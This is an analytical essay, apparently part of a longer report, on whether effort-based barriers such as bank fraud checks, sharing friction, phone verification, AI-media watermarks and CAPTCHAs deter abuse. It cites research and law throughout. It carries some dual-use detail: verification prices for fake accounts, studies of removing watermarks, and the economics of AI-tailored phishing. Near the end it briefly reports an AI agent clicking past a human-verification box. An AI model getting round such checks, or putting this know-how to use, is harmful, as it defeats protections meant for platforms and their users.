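Banks can reply, with good reason, that total losses are a poor measure of the checks' effect, because nobody sees the fraud that would have happened without them. British losses rose by 6% between 2020 and 2025, but prices rose by more than a quarter, so losses fell in real terms. Fraud on British cards fell from 8.4p to 5.7p for every £100 spent between 2016 and 2025. In the European Economic Area, the fraud rate stayed at around 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024, even though the amount stolen grew.

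Criminals also seem to be attempting more scams. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, while losses from authorised payments rose by 19% across the industry. If both figures are right, the average loss per attempt fell by about 27%. But BioCatch counts the attempts it detects, so better detection would raise its count even if criminals made no more attempts.

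UK Finance's preferred figure is less persuasive. The organisation says banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Suppose a thief wants a £500 television and tries five stolen cards, and only the fifth works. The banks can report that they prevented £2,000 of fraud and lost £500, a success rate of 80%, although the thief got the television. If he would have stopped after one purchase anyway, the checks only delayed him by a few minutes.

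Surveys of victims don't show whether extra checks work either. More than 10% of people in Ireland reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). Strong customer authentication was introduced between those years, and it may still have prevented a great deal of card fraud while scams it wasn't designed to stop became more common.

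The checks probably kept losses from counterfeit cards, unauthorised payments and impostors well below what they would otherwise have been. There is much less reason to think they limited losses from investment scams, where losses have doubled since 2020 and the victim helps the criminal get past every check.

With better data, researchers could test this by comparing monthly losses at banks with and without the name check, much as the Dutch immobiliser study compared car models. Britain's largest banks introduced the check years before many smaller ones. If impostors moved to customers of unprotected banks, losses there should have risen as losses at the large banks fell. Comparing customers who use different checks is less reliable. Open Banking (2026), which oversees a British system for paying directly from a bank account, finds less fraud when people approve payments in an app than in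 a browser, but the two groups may differ in age or in what they buy.

A bank could test a stronger warning by showing it to a random half of the customers who make a certain kind of payment. It should follow both groups for at least a year, since victims of investment scams are slow to report them. It would also need to count later payments through other banks, because a determined scammer will tell a victim whose payment fails to open an account elsewhere.

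Records of the accounts that receive stolen money could show whether the same criminals have changed methods. If accounts that once collected diverted house deposits later received payments for fake investments, the name check probably pushed some impostors into a more profitable kind of fraud.

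## Does friction stop organised disinformation?

Disinformation depends on helpers, just as investment scams depend on victims who help the criminal get past the bank's warnings. The operators are high-stakes adversaries, such as state agencies or hired firms, with salaries or government contracts to protect. They can write a false story and post it from accounts they control, but it will usually reach a large audience only if ordinary users share it. These users gain very little from sharing it, and many believe it, so a small obstacle may be enough to put them off.

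### Forwarding limits

Until July 2018, WhatsApp users could forward a message to up to 256 people at once. The company began to limit forwarding after a series of lynchings in India linked to messages in WhatsApp groups, and in 2019 it set the limit at five, according to MIT Technology Review. WhatsApp reported that forwards fell by 25% worldwide. In April 2020 it limited messages that people had already forwarded many times to one chat at a time. The company said the number of these messages then fell by 70%, as reported in The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

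Both figures include jokes and family news, so they don't measure how many falsehoods the limits stopped. They also exclude messages that people resend without the forwarding button. Poynter (2018) reported that fact-checkers in Brazil had seen users save images and resend them as original messages, which removed the "forwarded" label.

*Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) tests WhatsApp's forwarding limit of five by modelling rumours as infections. The researchers joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, tracked 784,000 different images around elections, and identified which groups shared members. In their simulation, one random user starts a rumour, and anyone who receives it can forward it to only a set number of groups.

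In the model, the limits slowed a rumour's spread roughly tenfold, but a very contagious rumour still reached everybody in the connected part of the network. The model covers only public groups, and most WhatsApp conversations are private.

A delay can still prevent harm if people lose interest before the rumour reaches them. About 80% of the real images stopped circulating within two days. In the simulation with a limit of five, a rumour usually had to stay interesting for about 100 rounds of sharing to reach more than half of the users. A false report that a polling station has closed is useless to its author once the election is over. Similarly, a crack for a computer game costs the publisher little once the game has been out for twelve weeks.

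De Freitas Melo and colleagues warned that professional teams might write especially alarming stories that would spread despite the limit. Professionals can also do the extra work. Sending a message to 256 chats in batches of five takes 52 rounds of forwarding, which an employee could finish in under nine minutes at ten seconds a round.

### Prompts before sharing

*How online misinformation works* (2025) suggests that people take so little care over what they repost partly because reposting takes one tap. In 2020 Twitter (now X) began prompting users to read an article before retweeting it if they hadn't opened it.

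*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) compared several prompts in one experiment during the 2022 American midterm elections. The researchers showed 3,501 Twitter users two false and two true political tweets, then asked whether they wanted to share one. Among users who saw no prompt, 28% shared a false tweet and 30% shared a true one. The table shows how each prompt changed these rates, in percentage points.

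| What users had to do or see first | False tweets | True tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Click once more to confirm | −3.6 | No effect |
| Read a warning that much false news circulates | −11.5 | +8.1 |
| See an offer of a fact-check | −13.6 | −7.8 |
| Rate the tweets' accuracy and political slant | −14.1 | No effect |

The extra click is the purest example of friction, but it reduced sharing of false tweets the least, by about an eighth. The short warning took hardly any effort to read but reduced sharing by about two-fifths. Guriev and colleagues estimate that the prompts worked partly by adding effort and partly by reminding users of their reputation, and hardly at all by changing users' beliefs. A paid operator using false names has no reputation to protect, so these prompts should affect operators even less than the table suggests.

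Twitter tried a similar obstacle on its whole service from 20 October 2020, shortly before the presidential election. Anyone who pressed the retweet button saw a box inviting them to add a comment, which would turn the retweet into a "quote tweet". They could leave the box empty and retweet as before. Twitter (2020) reported that retweets fell by 23% and quote tweets rose by 26%, for a net fall of 20%. These percentages imply that quote tweets had made up only about 6% of sharing. For every 100 shares before the change, there were about 22 fewer retweets and fewer than two additional quote tweets after it.

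The comments weren't very thoughtful either. About 45% of the additional quote tweets contained a single word. Twitter restored the old button on 16 December.

*Sharing News Left and Right* (Ershov and Morales, 2024) examines how the change affected more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets. Retweets fell by over 15% on average, but no more for outlets with a poor record of accuracy than for reliable ones. They fell by about 20% for liberal outlets and only 5% for conservative ones, apparently because conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. Ershov and Morales conclude that the policy failed because it didn't reduce misinformation relative to factual news, though false stories probably did spread less than before.

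Some unpaid users are also determined enough to get around friction, as a paid operator would. When Twitter disabled retweets on one of Donald Trump's tweets about the election, his supporters switched to quoting it, according to the Election Integrity Partnership's *Examining Twitter’s policy against election-related misinformation in action*.

### Tests on live platforms

Prompts have had much smaller effects in people's ordinary feeds than in surveys. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes two trials by Hause Lin and colleagues, who bought ads reminding people to consider accuracy before sharing. In the Facebook trial, which covered 33 million users, the ads reduced misinformation sharing by 2.6% among those who had shared it before. On Twitter the reduction was up to 6.3%. An ad is a weaker obstacle than a pop-up because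 users can scroll past it, and the Facebook trial followed users for only an hour.

Other advertising campaigns have had no clear effect. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* reports two studies that targeted 967,640 X users with either a video about emotional manipulation or a control video. The first video made no meaningful difference to what people posted or shared. The researchers think X's imprecise ad targeting probably spoiled the test. They also found that measuring the effect over one hour, six hours or a day could give opposite results, each of them statistically significant. That calls for caution about Facebook's one-hour figure, though random noise is a much smaller problem with 33 million people. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) used ads to encourage X users to follow a wider range of accounts, but their networks didn't change.

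Prompts at the moment of sharing seem to do better. In the experiment reported in *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025), between 22% and 34% of the people who had chosen to share disinformation changed their minds after a prompt, depending on its wording.

The effect of friction also depends on what else is in the feed. *Fighting misinformation with truth* describes an experiment with 10,000 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, in which prompts to think before sharing could reduce misinformation more than fact-checks did. The prompts worked much better when users also saw true stories that they could easily tell from the false ones. Felten made a similar point about music, that an obstacle does more when there is a good alternative.

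### From fewer shares to fewer readers

A small fall in sharing can greatly reduce an operator's audience, because every share can lead to others. Suppose an operator shows a story to 1,000 people, and each person who sees it brings it to an average of R others. If R is below 1, the story eventually dies out after reaching

1,000 / (1 − R)

people in total. The table shows what happens if friction cuts sharing by 15%, about the fall that Ershov and Morales found.

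| R before the cut | Total reach before | Total reach after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,739 | −13% |
| 0.8 | 5,000 | 3,125 | −38% |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 4,255 | −57% |
| 0.95 | 20,000 | 5,195 | −74% |

Friction therefore helps most against stories that were close to going viral. A 15% cut can't contain a story with an R of 1.5, because R is still almost 1.3 and the story keeps growing. Likewise, the limit in the WhatsApp simulation slowed highly viral rumours but did not stop them.

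An operator can also make up for lost shares by showing the story to more people at the start. With an R of 0.9, the operator would need to start with 2,350 people instead of 1,000.

The effects of friction may be less predictable in real networks. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022 and simulated several interventions. In the simulations, accuracy prompts reduced retweets only modestly. But the model estimates how often people retweet politicians and news outlets each month and doesn't follow individual stories from person to person, so it is a poor test of how much small reductions add up.

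### What 10,000 accounts cost

To reach more people at the start, an operator needs more accounts, and so more verification codes from SIM farms. The table compares the average price of a code for each platform, taken from the University of Cambridge index, with the budget of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran false American personas. According to the US indictment of February 2018, the agency's monthly budget was over $1.25 million by September 2016.

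| Platform | Average price of one verification | Cost of 10,000 | Share of the agency's monthly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $0.08 | $800 | 0.06% |
| X or Instagram | $0.10 | $1,000 | 0.08% |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $1,100 | 0.09% |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $8,900 | 0.7% |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $10,200 | 0.8% |

The budget is eight years older than the prices and also paid for work aimed at Russians, but the accounts cost so little that neither fact changes the comparison much. Even if Meta removed all 10,000 accounts every day, replacing them would cost $24,000 a month. At the 21% success rate of the worse supplier in the Cambridge test, it would cost about $114,000, or 9% of the budget.

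Strict rules on SIM cards raise the price of verifying fake accounts. Ten thousand verifications with Japanese numbers would cost about $49,300, compared with $800 for Russian ones. But an operator who wants to influence Japanese readers on Facebook can register the accounts in a cheaper country, since few readers will notice where they were registered. Japan's rules give more protection on WhatsApp and Telegram, where the operator needs a local number. Russia has banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped selling verifications with Russian numbers but still sold them with numbers from other countries.

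A newly verified account is also less useful than one with a following, because it has no readers and may not last long enough to find any. Meta, which owns Facebook, says in its *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* that it removed many of six newly found influence networks early in their efforts to build an audience. In its *Q3 2024 Adversarial Threat Report*, it says it removed five others before they had gained any authentic audience on its apps. The operators could buy new accounts for a few cents each but would have to start looking for readers again.

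### Doppelganger

The Russian campaign Doppelganger has gone through this many times. Its operators copy the websites of real newspapers, fill the copies with articles against Ukraine and its allies, and promote them on social media. Meta and the research group EU DisinfoLab exposed it in September 2022. Meta removed 1,633 Facebook accounts and 703 pages, through which the operators had spent around $105,000 on advertising. Phone verification for 1,633 new accounts would cost about $130 at the Cambridge index's prices.

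The operators came back and widened the campaign. By August 2023 they had added the United States and Israel to their targets, and Meta called the campaign the most "aggressively persistent" covert Russian operation since 2017, as The Washington Times (2023) reported.

Blocking the links had a more lasting effect than removing accounts. At first the operators linked to web addresses that closely resembled those of real newspapers. When Meta blocked these, the operators switched to long or unrelated addresses that redirected readers to the fake sites. CyberScoop reported that the new links looked more obviously fake and that fewer people clicked on them.

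The operators also bought advertisements. DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets Ukrainian and French audiences via Facebook ads* (2024) counted more than 500, and Meta typically removed them within a day. In April 2024 the operators stopped posting either kind of link on Meta's platforms, so they could no longer send Facebook users straight to the fake newspapers.

The campaign continued, though. According to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report*, it had shifted its focus away from the United States, Ukraine and Poland, and still posted no links. Meta quickly detected most attempts to obtain accounts or run ads, and judged that the campaign was achieving little on its apps. Meta has an interest in that conclusion and can only report on accounts it has found, but the operators are unlikely to have given up links that still worked.

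On X, operators that Meta had forced to abandon links could carry on with almost no interference. In July 2024 the campaign group Alliance4Europe reported 623 posts that were still online. Nearly six weeks later, X had suspended only one of the accounts behind them, according to the group's *Fool Me Once*.

In September 2024 the US Justice Department moved to seize 32 of the campaign's domains and published an affidavit with internal documents from the organisations behind the campaign. Packet Storm's *Russian ‘Doppelganger’ influence campaign exposed through internal documents, seized accounts* names them as Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog. The Treasury imposed sanctions at the same time. At $10 each, 32 new domains would cost $320. DomainTools, a company that tracks internet addresses, describes an operation set up to replace seized sites quickly.

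The cost of later removals is harder to determine. Meta's report on 2025 covers only the influence networks the company removed in the last quarter of that year, and much of the report is about scams and other crime.

Twitter's earlier record on health misinformation also suggests that platforms can hurt automated campaigns. Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026), in *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*, examined a decade of removals, warnings and limits on visibility. Most of these measures affected bots for years but may not have deterred humans. This appears to contradict critics of friction, since a bot usually has an organised operator. But many bots belong to low-budget spam businesses with little at stake in any one account, and a well-funded operator may run bots convincing enough that researchers count them as people.

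### Does anyone believe it?

Doppelganger's survival doesn't show that it persuaded anyone. When Meta first removed the network, only about 4,000 accounts followed its Facebook pages, despite the $105,000 in advertising. Euronews (2024) reported that the posts Alliance4Europe studied on X received 4.6 million views, an average of 2,025 each. Even this may overstate the audience, because views can be bought. Dek, of the Cambridge team, and colleagues found in 2022 that 90,000 fake views cost about €10, so 4.6 million would cost roughly €510.

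The Internet Research Agency was better funded and reached far more people, but researchers have struggled to find any effect on those people. In a 2023 study in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues compared American Twitter users' survey answers with what had appeared in their feeds before the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of exposures to the agency's posts, and strong Republicans saw the most. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

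Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who studied leaked files from Social Design Agency, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that the firm exaggerated its success to the officials who funded it, and that alarmed Western coverage helped it do so. If Rid is right, the firm has its government contract at stake, and that contract doesn't depend much on how many people believe its articles. Blocking links and suspending accounts won't make the firm quit as long as the contract pays for replacements, but these measures can still prevent most of the harm by keeping the articles away from readers.

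Getting past a phone check gives an influence operation only the chance to talk to people, unlike in fraud, where a criminal who gets past the checks takes the money.

There is also evidence that disinformation can influence people. A study of Twitter users can miss a small effect that would matter in a close election, and Guriev and colleagues cite experiments in which false political news was highly persuasive to readers. DFRLab argues in *the Russian influence operations targeting the 2024 US elections* (2024) that a single forged article rarely spreads far, but that persistent, coordinated impersonation of news sites can have a tangible impact.

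An operation can also have a large effect without much of a following. In late 2023, blue Stars of David appeared on buildings in Paris, and pictures of them spread quickly and caused a public controversy. According to EU DisinfoLab, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference found that over a thousand X bots affiliated with one of Doppelganger's websites were involved. Phone verification for a thousand X accounts costs about $100. A prompt to check accuracy would probably not have slowed the pictures much, because the stars really were on the buildings.

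## Do watermarks and provenance labels face the same problem as copy protection?

A provenance mark is a watermark, label or signed record that shows where a piece of media came from. It can warn viewers when someone passes off an AI-made video as a recording of a real event, but it can't show whether a caption is true. The photographs of blue stars in Paris, for example, were genuine, so a label for AI-made pictures would not have applied to them. Critics expect provenance marks to fail much as copy protection did, because someone who wants to deceive viewers can remove the mark before posting.

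### How the marks work

A visible label is a logo or caption on the picture. People can read it without special software, but it spoils the picture a little, and anyone can crop it out.

Signed metadata is a record stored in the file with the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google and Adobe. When a camera or image generator that follows the standard saves a file, it adds a note of what made the file and when. It also calculates a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and signs the note and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Editing the picture or the note invalidates the signature, but deleting the record leaves an ordinary file, and most files online have no record.

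A hidden watermark is a pattern that people can't see or hear but software can detect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the example of two green squares that look identical although their colour codes differ by a single bit. A program could spread such differences across an image, but rotating or resizing the image would probably destroy the pattern. Google's SynthID, introduced in 2023, is more robust. Google trained one neural network to add a faint pattern and another to recognise it after common changes such as cropping and compression.

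*Beyond Watermarks* (CFR, 2024), by Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, describes a popular way to hide a watermark in text, in which the model favours a randomly chosen part of its vocabulary. Suppose the favoured words make up 50% of ordinary writing and 65% of the model's. A 200-word text from the model then contains about 130 of them, and fewer than one in 10,000 human texts of that length would have as many by chance. A 20-word comment from the model contains about 13, and roughly one in eight human comments of that length has at least that many. If somebody rewords half of the 200-word text, the count falls to about 115, and one in fifty human texts would have at least that many. The watermark is therefore much more useful for a long, unedited essay than for a short post.

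### Reposting and removal

| Mark | Ordinary reposting | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Usually survives unless somebody crops the picture | Takes seconds with an online tool |
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Often disappears | Easy to delete, but hard to alter without breaking the signature |
| Hidden watermark | Often survives, depending on the design | Harder, but researchers have defeated many designs |

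Most people who lose the metadata do so unintentionally. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and EFF notes that social networks often delete metadata automatically to save space and to keep users from accidentally revealing where they took a photo.

Hidden watermarks vary more in how easily they can be removed. Legislative staff in California warned in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) that screenshots and file compression can strip them. Google designed SynthID to survive such changes. But Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that VINE, a watermark from 2025, failed after a crop of less than 1% of the image, which somebody could make by accident.

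Pleimling and colleagues mainly studied deliberate removal. In eight case studies, they used ordinary image-generation models against six protection schemes, including hidden watermarks and marks meant to prevent face manipulation or the copying of an artist's style. The models removed the protection, and did so better than specialised tools in the four case studies that compared the two. More capable models worked better, and the researchers tried and failed to design a mark that would resist them. The study did not test SynthID. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their removal tool, UnMarker, defeated SynthID on 79% of the images they tried, but Google disputed the figure.

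In 2023 Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they considered natural, an attacker can always remove a hidden watermark without much loss of quality. The proof does not establish how much work this takes in practice. A watermark can therefore be a useful effort-based barrier, but better engineering is unlikely to make it impossible to remove.

### Sora 2

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Every video carried a C2PA provenance record and a visible logo of a small cloud with cartoon eyes. The company also kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora.

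Within days, about half a dozen websites offered to remove the logo. A reporter tried three of them for 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each removed the logo cleanly in seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable because similar tools had appeared within hours of earlier generators' release.

An AI-made clip showed a woman on a subway train proposing to a stranger, and a copy without a watermark got almost five million likes on TikTok. As with a song stripped of its copy protection, only one person had to post a clean copy. Everyone who shared it afterwards spread an unmarked video, probably without knowing it had ever had a watermark.

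A fake proposal does little harm. But Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, also showed 404 Media unmarked clips of a child begging for bail money and of a woman telling a reporter that her polling place had closed. OpenAI's internal search tools might have traced clips like these to Sora, but a frightened parent would have had no access to the tools.

### People who leave the mark on

Tobac thinks C2PA metadata still works against people who churn out AI videos but aren't very persistent, and both she and Farid want companies to keep using watermarks. Google said in November 2025 that it had added its SynthID watermark to more than 20 billion pieces of content. Most of the people who made that content probably had no reason to remove the watermark.

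An intact mark helps viewers only if a platform reads it and shows a label. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video, with its C2PA record, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. In a larger test that year, the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

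Suppose people post 1,000 AI-made videos and 900 of them still have their marks. A platform that labels 30% of marked videos labels 270. Preventing all mark removal would raise that number to only 300, while labelling 90% of marked videos would raise it to 810. The platform's failure to label marked videos therefore reduces the total number of labels far more than removal tools do, though the 100 videos without marks may still do most of the harm.

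Labels can even make those 100 videos more convincing. Suppose one video in ten is AI-made. Without labels, a viewer should give any video a 10% chance of being AI-made. If labels appear on 90% of AI-made videos and on no real ones, only 1.1% of unlabelled videos are AI-made. Viewers then have good reason to trust unlabelled videos more, and a fraudster who strips the label benefits from that trust. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020, when warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe false headlines without warnings.

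People can also add an AI mark to a genuine picture or recording. A politician caught on camera could have somebody circulate a marked copy of the recording and then dismiss the original as fake. Copy protection doesn't have this problem, because breaking DRM on a film doesn't make people doubt that legitimate copies are genuine.

### Microsoft's objections to watermark policing

Biddle and three other Microsoft engineers, who described the darknet in 2002, also considered a plan to put watermark detectors in music and video players. A player that detected a watermark would not play the file, or would ask for a licence. The engineers expected this to fail for several reasons, only some of which apply to AI media.

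The commercial objection to putting watermark detectors in media players was that a player with a detector does less for its owner, so customers would avoid it unless the law required detectors. This objection is much weaker for detectors of AI media, because people who don't want to be fooled benefit from a phone that warns them about a fake video asking for bail money. It does apply to image generators, because a person who wants to deceive others will choose one that adds no watermark.

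They also knew of no watermark that could survive simple changes to a file. Designers could make the mark stronger, but the detector would then have to search through a huge number of possible alterations to find it. Today's detectors handle accidental changes much better, but the removal studies show that deliberate changes can still defeat them.

The detectors would also need a secret key, usually the same one in every player. Once somebody extracted it, everyone could learn how to remove the mark. Google can avoid this by running its detector on its own servers, and checking a C2PA signature requires no secret. Google also avoids the updating problem that Biddle and colleagues described. Users could replace a software detector, while a hardware detector would stay in people's homes for years after somebody had defeated it.

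A detector on a company's server can still help an attacker who is allowed to use it. *How Watermarks Fail*, Felten's 2006 post on Freedom to Tinker, explains that an attacker can use even a detector nobody can take apart to check whether a removal attempt has worked. He thought watermarks did best when only the publisher knew where to look, for example to find its own recordings in radio broadcasts. According to EFF, if everyone can use the detector, people can keep editing a fake until it passes. If only the AI company can use it, platforms have to send every post to that company, and people who want to check a private message have to share it with the company too.

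Biddle and colleagues were less pessimistic about fingerprinting, in which a publisher gives each buyer a slightly different copy so it can trace a leak. The publisher keeps the only detector, so buyers can't be sure they have removed the mark. An AI company that keeps a searchable log of its system's output gets some of the same benefit. Removing a video's marks doesn't change the log, although heavy editing may make a match harder to find.

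### The law in Europe and California

Both the European Union and California now require marks. The two European starting dates come from Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm. The Californian dates come from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) and the CalMatters (2026) text of the latest amendment, SB 1000.

| Date | Place | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | New AI systems must mark their output in a form that software can read, and organisations that publish deepfakes must label them visibly |
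| 30 September 2026 | California | Every publicly available image, video or audio generator must add a hidden disclosure, and its maker must provide a free checking tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | The marking rule extends to AI systems that were on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Platforms with over two million monthly users must look for provenance data, show it to users and not knowingly strip it |
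| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new cameras and phones must include provenance data by default |

California's rules had applied since 2 August to generators with over a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold. It also dropped a requirement that companies offer users a visible label, partly because the bill's author feared people would take unlabelled content for authentic. The European rule covers text as well as images, video and audio, and companies that break it face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

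California requires hidden disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only where this is technically feasible. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, quoted in full in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), has a similar condition. A company can therefore comply by using a mark that a determined person can remove. California also lets companies restrict access to their checking tools to prevent misuse, which partly addresses Felten's warning.

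The European Commission published a voluntary code in June 2026 to help companies comply with the law. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says no single technique meets all the law's requirements, so companies that sign the code must use at least two for most content. IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, says these are a hidden watermark and signed metadata, for which only C2PA currently qualifies. By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission (2026).

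Using both metadata and a watermark helps a great deal against accidental loss. Suppose reposting destroys the metadata in 80% of files and the watermark in 20%. If the losses are independent, only 16% of files lose both. The losses are not independent when somebody sets out to remove every mark, so a second mark adds much less protection against that person.

Checking a mark is still awkward. Fact-checkers have had to upload an image to each AI company's tool separately, and signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their tools work together. Tools for checking text are further behind. On the day the last European deadline passed, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that companies were struggling to let the public check whether their tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on text watermarks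 at OpenAI, told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by the lack of effective detection tools.

A watermark or label on a fake nude image of a pupil would not help that pupil, because the classmates sharing it already know it is fake. The EU has separately banned AI systems that make such images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

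### A return of DRM?

In *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn't work*, the security engineer Alec Muffett attacked an early draft of California's platform rules as a form of DRM. The draft barred large platforms, including messaging apps and web browsers, from stripping provenance data. An app that shrinks a photograph before sending it changes the file, so the old signature no longer matches. Muffett argued that the app's developer would need a secret key to sign the new version and would have to hide it from the app's own users. DVD players contain a key hidden from their owners in much the same way. This would be especially hard for open-source apps, whose code anyone can read and change.

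The final law is narrower. It bars platforms from "knowingly" stripping the data, but only to the extent that keeping it is technically feasible. It leaves out browsers, and it covers messaging services only if they let a user reach more than 100 people at once. Signal, the private messaging app that Muffett wanted to protect, allows groups of up to 1,000, so it may still be covered.

Another part of the law is more like DRM. From January 2027, websites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer a generator that adds no mark. Klyman and DiResta point out that users of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, can disable its watermark by changing one line of code. An American hosting company will have to obey the rule, but an anonymous user can get an altered model elsewhere. The ban on DVD copying tools similarly stopped RealNetworks but not anonymous copiers.

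EFF also expects watermarks to fail, though it doesn't compare them with DRM. It argues that governments can build their own generators and won't mark their propaganda. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, accepts the idea of a marking code but asks for stronger rules on open models and, because a signed record could contain personal data, on privacy.

Klyman and DiResta, who defend watermarks, expect them to inconvenience average users and probably reduce the amount of manipulative content, but to be only a "minimal deterrent for sophisticated adversaries". They want watermarks used alongside laws against particular harms and other ways of detecting AI media. Their case is reasonable if casual users' fakes do much of the damage, or if there are so many of them that moderators can't find the dangerous fakes.

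### Copy protection, marks and checks compared

| | Copy protection | Watermarks on AI media | Login checks | Payment checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the adversary hold the protected object? | Yes, a customer has the film at home | Yes, the person who made the fake has the file | No, the account is on the provider's server | No, the bank holds the money |
| Is one leak enough? | Yes, one unlocked copy can serve everyone | Yes for that fake, but the next one needs its own removal | No, a stolen login usually opens one account | No, a theft usually affects one customer |
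| Can the defender update the defence? | Mostly for new releases only | Platforms can update detectors, but not marks in files people already have | Yes, for all accounts at once | Yes, for all future payments at once |
| Does the value fade with time? | Quickly for games, slowly for songs | Quickly for an election rumour, slowly for a reusable scam video | Slowly | Hardly at all |
| Does each new harm need a new act? | No, other people pass on the copy | Not if people share the fake, but a fraudster still has to approach each victim | Yes, for each account | Yes, for each payment |

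Watermarks and provenance labels face the same problem as DRM when someone makes a fake and wants to hide its origin. That person has the file and unlimited time to work on it, and one success is enough if others share the result. A bank is in a much better position because a thief has to go through it to get the money, so it can limit the number of attempts, demand another check, or refuse. The maker of a fake doesn't control the audience, so a platform can still decide whether to recommend the fake, label it, or accept it as an advertisement.

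Watermarks and provenance labels face less resistance from their audience than copy protection does. Copy protection has to restrain customers, many of whom would like an unlocked copy. Most people who see a fake bail video would rather know that it is fake, so they have no reason to look for an unmarked copy or disable the detector on their phone. Some viewers won't care, especially if a political fake flatters their own side.

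Signed records of genuine media resemble DRM even less. Both EFF and Muffett prefer them to marks on fakes, because a photographer or newspaper wants to keep proof that a picture is authentic. An impostor has to forge a signature rather than delete one, and Doppelganger's operators could not have forged the signatures of the newspapers they copied.

Tricking a device into signing the wrong thing may be easier than forging a signature, which is very hard. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image it had not taken. Revoking the certificates let Nikon withdraw trust from the affected signatures, whereas a film studio can't recall a film once its copy protection has been broken.

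Provenance records protect only media that have them. A reader who knows that a newspaper signs all its photographs can be suspicious of an unsigned one attributed to it, but most cameras don't sign anything. California's rule for cameras and phones won't apply to devices that people already own, so for years after 2028 a missing record will prove nothing about an eyewitness's video.

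## How does AI change the price of effort?

Many effort-based barriers worked because human attention and skill were scarce. A person had to read the distorted letters on a sign-up page, research each target of a tailored scam, and write every comment that a fake persona posted. AI can now do much of this for cents. But a fraud group still needs SIM cards, bank accounts and money mules, which AI doesn't make cheaper. How much protection a barrier loses therefore depends on how much of an abuser's expense was human labor.

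### Four jobs that used to need people

In Herley's example, a criminal who spent an hour tailoring each message could reach only 386 people for $2,800. In late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested a program that searched the web for each volunteer, wrote a profile and used it to write a phishing email. 54% of recipients clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The study had only 101 participants in four groups, so the 54% could easily be off by 20 points, and someone who clicks a link may still not hand over a password.

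Suppose such a program reads 20,000 words about each person, at $1 per million words. Each victim then costs two cents, and $2,800 now covers 140,000 people. This is still far too expensive for the pharmacy spam Herley analysed, but it makes tailored messages affordable for anyone who expects to earn more than a few cents from each, including most people who steal passwords or bank details. Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make a large campaign up to 50 times as profitable.

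The price of solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that check whether a visitor is human, has changed much less because human labour was already so cheap. Marti Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that solving services charged about $1 per thousand puzzles and paid some workers half that. In late 2025 the company Roundtable tested general-purpose AI agents on Google's picture puzzles, and the best solved 60%. If each attempt cost a cent in computing, a thousand solved puzzles would have cost about $17, far more than the human services charged. Small specialised programs are cheaper, and in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich trained one that solved every picture challenge they gave it.

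AI saves a bulk abuser at most a tenth of a cent per puzzle. It matters more to casual abusers, who would never have opened an account with a solving service. In July 2025 a user posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent ticking a "verify you are human" box while doing another task. Someone who uses an agent like this may not notice the barrier.

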